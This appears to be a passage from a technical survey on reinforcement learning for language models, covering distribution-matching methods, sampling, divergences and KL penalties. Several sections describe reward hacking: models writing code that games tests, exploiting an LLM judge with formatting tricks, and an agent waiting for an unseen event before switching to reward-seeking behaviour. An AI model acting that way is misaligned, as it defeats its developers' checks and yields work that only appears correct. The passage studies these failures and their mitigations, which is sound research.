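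FlowRL still performs well. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it averaged 48.4% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its lead over GRPO was only 3.2 points. On a programming test, FlowRL's pass@16 was 56.3%, compared with 52.3% for GRPO. When a language model scored the variety of solutions to competition problems, FlowRL received nearly twice PPO's score.

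These results don't show that distribution matching caused the gain. When Zhu and colleagues left out the reweighting of outdated samples, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. That implementation detail affected the average more than the choice between FlowRL and GRPO did.

### DMPO

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise FlowRL for keeping the reverse KL and present their own method, DMPO, as an approximation to the forward KL. Within each group of answers sampled for GRPO, DMPO gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(reward/temperature) and a policy share proportional to exp(average log-probability per token). It then adds the average squared difference between the two shares to the usual GRPO loss.

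This is not a forward KL, because a squared difference is the same in both directions and the GRPO part of the loss still maximises reward. The paper defends the substitution by saying that squared error resembles KL when the two distributions are close, but the forward and reverse KL are then nearly equal too. The direction matters when the policy has almost dropped a good answer. The forward KL would then become very large, whereas the squared difference can't, which is why the paper uses it. The group also comes from the policy, so it won't include an answer that the policy no longer produces.

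The main test uses problems such as finding a short route through many cities, which have many valid answers but few good ones. The score compares each answer with one from a conventional solver. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems given as text, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems given as images, against 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. On six mathematics tests, DMPO averaged 44.5%, against 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL. FlowRL did worse than GRPO on the mathematics tests, the reverse of the result in its own paper, so the ranking evidently depends on the model, the data and the settings.

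DMPO may be better at optimising without being better at preventing collapse. On the image problems, the matching term without GRPO scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone. The DMPO paper also reports that DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, which it interprets as confidence. It measures solution quality but doesn't report how many different problems each model could solve given many attempts.

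### Sampling from the target without training the model

Rejection sampling, which discards the base model's texts until one passes the checker, reaches the filtered distribution exactly. If a share A of the base model's texts pass, it needs 1/A attempts on average. A problem that the model solves half the time takes two attempts, but rare texts take many more. According to Go and colleagues, GPT-2 used the word "amazing" in about one text in 1,000 and "amusing" in about six in 100,000, so it would take about 1,000 attempts to get a text with "amazing" and about 17,000 to get one with "amusing".

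Rejection sampling is faster when the samples come from a trained policy, but the accepted texts then follow that policy's proportions. Any proof that the policy no longer produces after training will be missing from them.

Much of the waste comes from finishing texts that were hopeless from the start. Sequential Monte Carlo writes many texts in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping others as it goes. The "twisted" version, which Zhao and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, learns to estimate how well each partial text will turn out. The ideal estimate for a filtered target is the chance that the base model will complete the text acceptably, which is the backward message from planning as inference. Suppose 50 partial proofs have a 40% chance of success and another 50 have a 10% chance. Resampling 100 proofs in proportion to those chances leaves about 80 copies from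 the first group and 20 from the second. The base model stays unchanged, but the method requires training the estimator, and a run with 100 texts in progress takes about 100 times as many tokens as writing a single text. Repeated copying can also leave many of the final texts with the same opening.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use no reward, checker or training. Their target is the base model's distribution raised to a power, usually the fourth, and rescaled. With the fourth power, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. They sharpen the distribution directly because reinforcement learning seems mostly to sharpen what the base model already does.

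Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens the distribution over each token separately, rather than the distribution over complete texts, so it doesn't take account of where each token leads. Suppose a model starts with "A" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending, and with "B" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings. The four complete texts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Squaring these gives "A" a weight of 0.16 and "B" a total of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the model would start with "A" 57% of the time. Squaring the first-word probabilities instead, as a temperature of 0.5 does, gives "A" a weight of 0.16 and "B" a weight of 0.36, so the model would start with "B" 69% of the time.

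The sampler builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it makes ten attempts to improve what it has written so far. It picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)⁴ g(old)] / [p(old)⁴ g(new)])

where p is the base model's probability and g is the probability of proposing that version. The unknown normalising constant cancels. For answers of average length, this takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

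The table gives single-answer accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. GRPO had trained on mathematics only.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics and beats it on programming, but lowering the temperature accounts for most of the improvement and requires no extra computation. The largest advantage over GRPO that Karan and Du report is nearly 60 points, on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, but in that case GRPO had made the model worse than it was before training.

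On MATH500, power sampling beat GRPO whenever the model had more than one attempt, and with many attempts it matched the base model's coverage. These results are encouraging, but they describe the sampler, which may not reach its target distribution. Raising a distribution to the fourth power concentrates it a great deal, and ten rewrites per block may not be enough to sample from the result accurately. The method also needs extra computation for every answer, whereas training happens once. Anyone with a checker could use the same number of tokens to generate about nine ordinary attempts and keep any correct one, so the method is most attractive where no checker exists. *Power-SMC*, a faster version cited in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), combines the sharpened target with sequential Monte Carlo.

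### The price of coverage

A trained model with better coverage usually gives more wrong answers. Kruszewski and colleagues prove a formula that shows why. If μ is the policy's share of correct answers and q₊ is its distribution over the correct ones alone, then

D_α(q||p) = (1 − μ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + μ^α D_α(q₊||p)

The first term penalises mistakes, and the second penalises wrong proportions among correct answers. As α → 0, the first term becomes −log μ, which is only 0.4 for a policy that is wrong a third of the time. As α → 1, the first term grows without limit for any policy that makes mistakes, while the second stays finite.

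Suppose there are three possible outputs, of which the first and last are correct and equally likely under the target. One policy, (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), gives the two correct outputs equal probability but is wrong 34% of the time. Another, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), is wrong only 10% of the time but strongly favours the first output. The first policy is closer to the target under forward KL, at 0.42 against 0.57. The second is closer under the α-divergence at α = 0.5, at 0.58 against 0.75, and much closer at α = 0.99.

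In the Lean experiment, the model with the best coverage was wrong on 38% of single attempts, compared with 30% for GRPO without a penalty, but it solved 15 more of the 200 problems within 256 attempts. That tradeoff is worthwhile when Lean rejects every false proof and wrong attempts waste only computing time.

Kruszewski and colleagues add that outputs failing the checker would matter more if the aim were to make a model follow rules of conduct. If the filter is meant to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, the developer can't accept the remaining failures in exchange for variety, and would have to keep the filter running after training.

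## When the reward or the starting model is wrong

If the checker accepts bad outputs, the filtered distribution will include them. Suppose a programming task comes with automatic tests. A base model solves the task honestly 1% of the time, and 0.1% of the time it writes code that exploits flaws in the tests to pass without solving the task. Its other attempts fail. Filtering on the tests removes the failures but keeps the ratio of ten honest programs to one cheat, so 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the remaining outputs are cheats.

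Now suppose cheating programs earn a reward of 1.5, honest programs 1, and failures 0. To get the tilted distribution, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian posterior, we multiply each program's probability under the starting model by exp(reward/β) and rescale the results to sum to 1.

| Policy | Fails | Honest | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Filtered | 0% | 91% | 9% |
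| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.03% | 6% | 94% |
| Reward maximiser | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 0.1, the extra 0.5 multiplies the odds of a cheating program over an honest one by e⁵, about 148, which outweighs the base model's ten-to-one odds in favour of honest programs. If the two scored the same, tilting would give 9% cheats again, while a reward maximiser could cheat anywhere from never to always. The generative framing therefore limits cheating only if the base model rarely cheats and the target doesn't magnify the difference in score.

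A developer who watches only the average reward would miss the problem. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that average from 0.98 to 1.47 but cuts the share of honest solutions from its peak of 35% to 6%.

### True reward rises, then falls

The same rise and fall appears in real models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

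As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results with n up to 60,000.

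Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score at a given distance from the starting model did not improve. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

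How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data the proxy has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified setting in which true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

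where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score grew about as fast as the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They chose among 8,192 existing answers to each prompt instead of training a policy, so the result may differ under training.

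### When rare errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can seriously exploit a heavy-tailed proxy reward even under a tight KL limit, which keeps the policy almost identical to the base model. A reward is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0.

Suppose a text from the base model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. A policy copies the base model except that it raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. Its average score rises by at least about 10, and its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15. If it instead raises the chance of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the gain is still at least about 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. The same method can produce any gain with an arbitrarily small divergence,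 so no KL limit above zero bounds the average proxy score. If the chance of scoring above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10 at either cutoff.

The theorem requires the scores of the base model's outputs to be heavy-tailed with a finite average. Each action must also have only one possible result, and the score must depend only on where the agent ends up. Text generation meets these last two conditions. The errors in the score don't have to be independent of true quality. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base model can hardly improve it.

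A heavy-tailed reward also undermines the Bayesian reading of fine-tuning. The average of exp(reward/β) under the base model is then infinite at every temperature β, so there is no tilted distribution for training to approach.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think training with a fixed β is more likely to raise both the reward and the divergence.

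They also prove a positive result. Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If both are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit and the proxy's distribution is continuous, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls. The reason is that

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

so tilting acts on V exactly as it would if there were no error. Some of the divergence goes on selecting lucky errors, but the true reward still rises.

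This result depends mainly on the error being independent of the true reward. In the programming example the rewards are bounded, so they have no heavy tail, yet tilting at β = 0.1 still produces 94% cheats. The error is 1.5 for a cheat and zero otherwise, so it occurs only where the true reward is zero. In a subtler case from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy is noisy when V lies between −1 and 1 and exact elsewhere. The error averages zero at every value of V, but as the proxy score required for selection rises, the average V of the selected outputs tends to zero, because the noise is more likely than V to produce an extreme score.

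Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality can't explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues found, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the two are related.

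### What the penalty achieves in practice

Many recent recipes leave out the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that this can be safe if the checker that provides the reward is good, but ruinous if it is weak. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics, with rewards from either a program or a language model of the same size. The language model was given the right answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on new problems, in percent.

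| Training | Program as checker | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, models learned to exploit the judge with surplus brackets and made-up formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage in this run. With a smaller model, the penalty helped much less. It raised accuracy under the judge from 20.7% to 24.2%, but lowered accuracy under the program from 52.1% to 44.2%.

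Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that these peaks are often errors, but concede that the method could make matters worse if a proxy reward were wrong over a broad, flat region.

They also tried resetting the base model in the KL penalty to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, i rounds of this have the same optimum as a single penalty with weight β/i. In a summarisation task, however, the resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and weakening the penalty without resets didn't do as well. How badly a trained model exploits its reward therefore depends on more than the target distribution.

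*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits how far the policy moves but leaves the faulty reward unchanged. The paper argues for correcting the reward instead. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives its sampling distribution from a worst case over an explicit class of possible rewards. This protection depends on the class including the right reward.

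### Other divergences and bounded rewards

The heavy-tail construction works because KL grows only with the logarithm of a probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(q||p) = ∑ q(x)²/p(x) − 1

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergences, a family whose order-2 member is log(1 + χ²). In the heavy-tail example, the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 for the first policy to 18.4 for the second, as the exploited errors become rarer. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the proxy reward for a wide class of heavy-tailed rewards, but this doesn't guarantee any improvement in true reward.

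At order 2, the optimal policy is proportional to

π₀(x) × max(r(x) − t, 0)

where the threshold t depends on how much divergence the designer allows. In the programming example, t = 0 gives 87% honest programs and 13% cheats. A tilted distribution at the same KL divergence from the base model, about 4.5, gives 57% cheats. But the protection depends on the limit. Once the allowed order-2 divergence reaches log 1,000, or 6.9, the optimal policy always cheats.

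Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, making the proxy reward artificially heavy-tailed by raising its size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. Every penalty had the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty.

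Using the forward KL penalty instead doesn't help in the programming example. At β = 0.1, it gives 93% cheats and only 0.2% honest programs. Tang and Munos found that common software applies this penalty by accident.

A simpler remedy is to cap the reward. With a cap of 1, cheats and honest programs score the same, and the tilted distribution at β = 0.1 again contains 9% cheats. This works because honest programs already reach the cap. If they typically scored 0.8 while cheats scored 1, the tilted distribution would still contain 42% cheats. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap can itself misstate the goal. Capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

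### An imitator in unfamiliar situations

A KL penalty can also fail because the base model is a poor guide to what trusted people would do. Designers may want an agent to stay close to those people's behaviour, but they can only measure its distance from a model of that behaviour.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model that imitates them gives it a probability of 0.1% because it can't rule the action out. A policy that matches the model also takes the action 0.1% of the time, so its KL divergence from the model is zero even though its divergence from the people's behaviour is infinite.

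In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this gap matters most in novel situations. They analyse an idealised imitator that weights every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Past data can't count against it, because it agrees with the ordinary hypothesis about everything so far.

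If describing the event and the reward-seeking behaviour adds 20 bits to the program, the hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the ordinary hypothesis's weight. An agent can then wait for the event and follow the reward-seeking policy for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence of at most about 20 log 2, or 14. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly.

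Their experiment used the language model Mixtral as both the base model and a student talking to a teacher. They trained the teacher's policy with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and limited its KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 over the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. Silence from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so most of the teacher's KL divergence came at the start. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the one trained with a limit of 20 in 88.7% of cases.

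A budget of 10 lets a policy always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent in this way as often as that. The result supports their claim that a policy can exploit simple patterns in an imitator, and it suggests that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. It doesn't test their claim that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple, and the idealised imitator is very different from any real model.

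Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives three actions the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another gives (0.9, 0, 0.1), the base policy is (0.9, 0, 0) and asks for help 10% of the time. As long as the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, no action gets more probability than the people would give it, so a policy's divergence from the people is never larger than its divergence from this base policy. Nobody knows how to compute the base policy efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also accept that it would hold back an agent whose best ideas would never occur to people.

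### A prior that is too sure of itself

A base policy can also be too confident where it has no data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in simulated robots. The base policy was a neural network trained on expert demonstrations to predict a bell curve over actions in each state. The curve should have been wide in states far from the demonstrations, but its spread shrank towards zero there.

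If the policy and the prior are bell curves with the same spread σ and means that differ by m, their KL divergence is m²/(2σ²). A prior with a tenth of the spread therefore makes the penalty for the same difference in means 100 times as large. The training gradient grows just as fast, and the penalty pushes the robot towards actions that the network has little basis for predicting. When Rudner and colleagues shrank the prior's spread but kept its mean fixed, training slowed down or failed.

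They got much better results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, they gave several priors the same mean and varied only how each computed its spread. Priors with spreads from neural networks led to success rates of at most 20%, even though all had a minimum spread and some averaged several networks. The Gaussian process led to a success rate of nearly 100%. In another task, however, using a Gaussian process with 15,000 data points made each round of training take about four times as long.

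In unfamiliar states, Rudner and colleagues widen the prior so that the robot can explore, whereas Cohen and colleagues remove probability so that the agent stops and asks. A wide prior suits a simulator, where a bad action does no harm, but it would be a poor safeguard for an agent whose mistakes can't be undone.

### Good answers the base model rarely gives

Even an accurate model of human writing can be a poor prior for good answers. Filtering keeps the base model's imbalances among the outputs it accepts, so a filter for factual accuracy wouldn't by itself correct the shortage of women in the biographies that Khalifa and colleagues studied.

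The base model most disadvantages excellent but unusual answers. Suppose it gives a routine solution 1% of the time and a brilliant one once in a trillion attempts. At β = 0.1, the brilliant solution needs a reward 2.3 higher than the routine one's to become equally likely. This is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because tilting can then change the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of at most about 22,000. The same limit applies to rare answers that cheat.

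Exploration bonuses may not solve this problem, since *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves a failure for KL penalties that extends to other α-divergences. Lowering β would make the brilliant solution more likely, but also any cheat with a higher score. A developer could instead add examples of unusual good solutions to the base model's training data. This would make such solutions more likely without making the cheats more likely, but only for kinds of solution that someone has already found.
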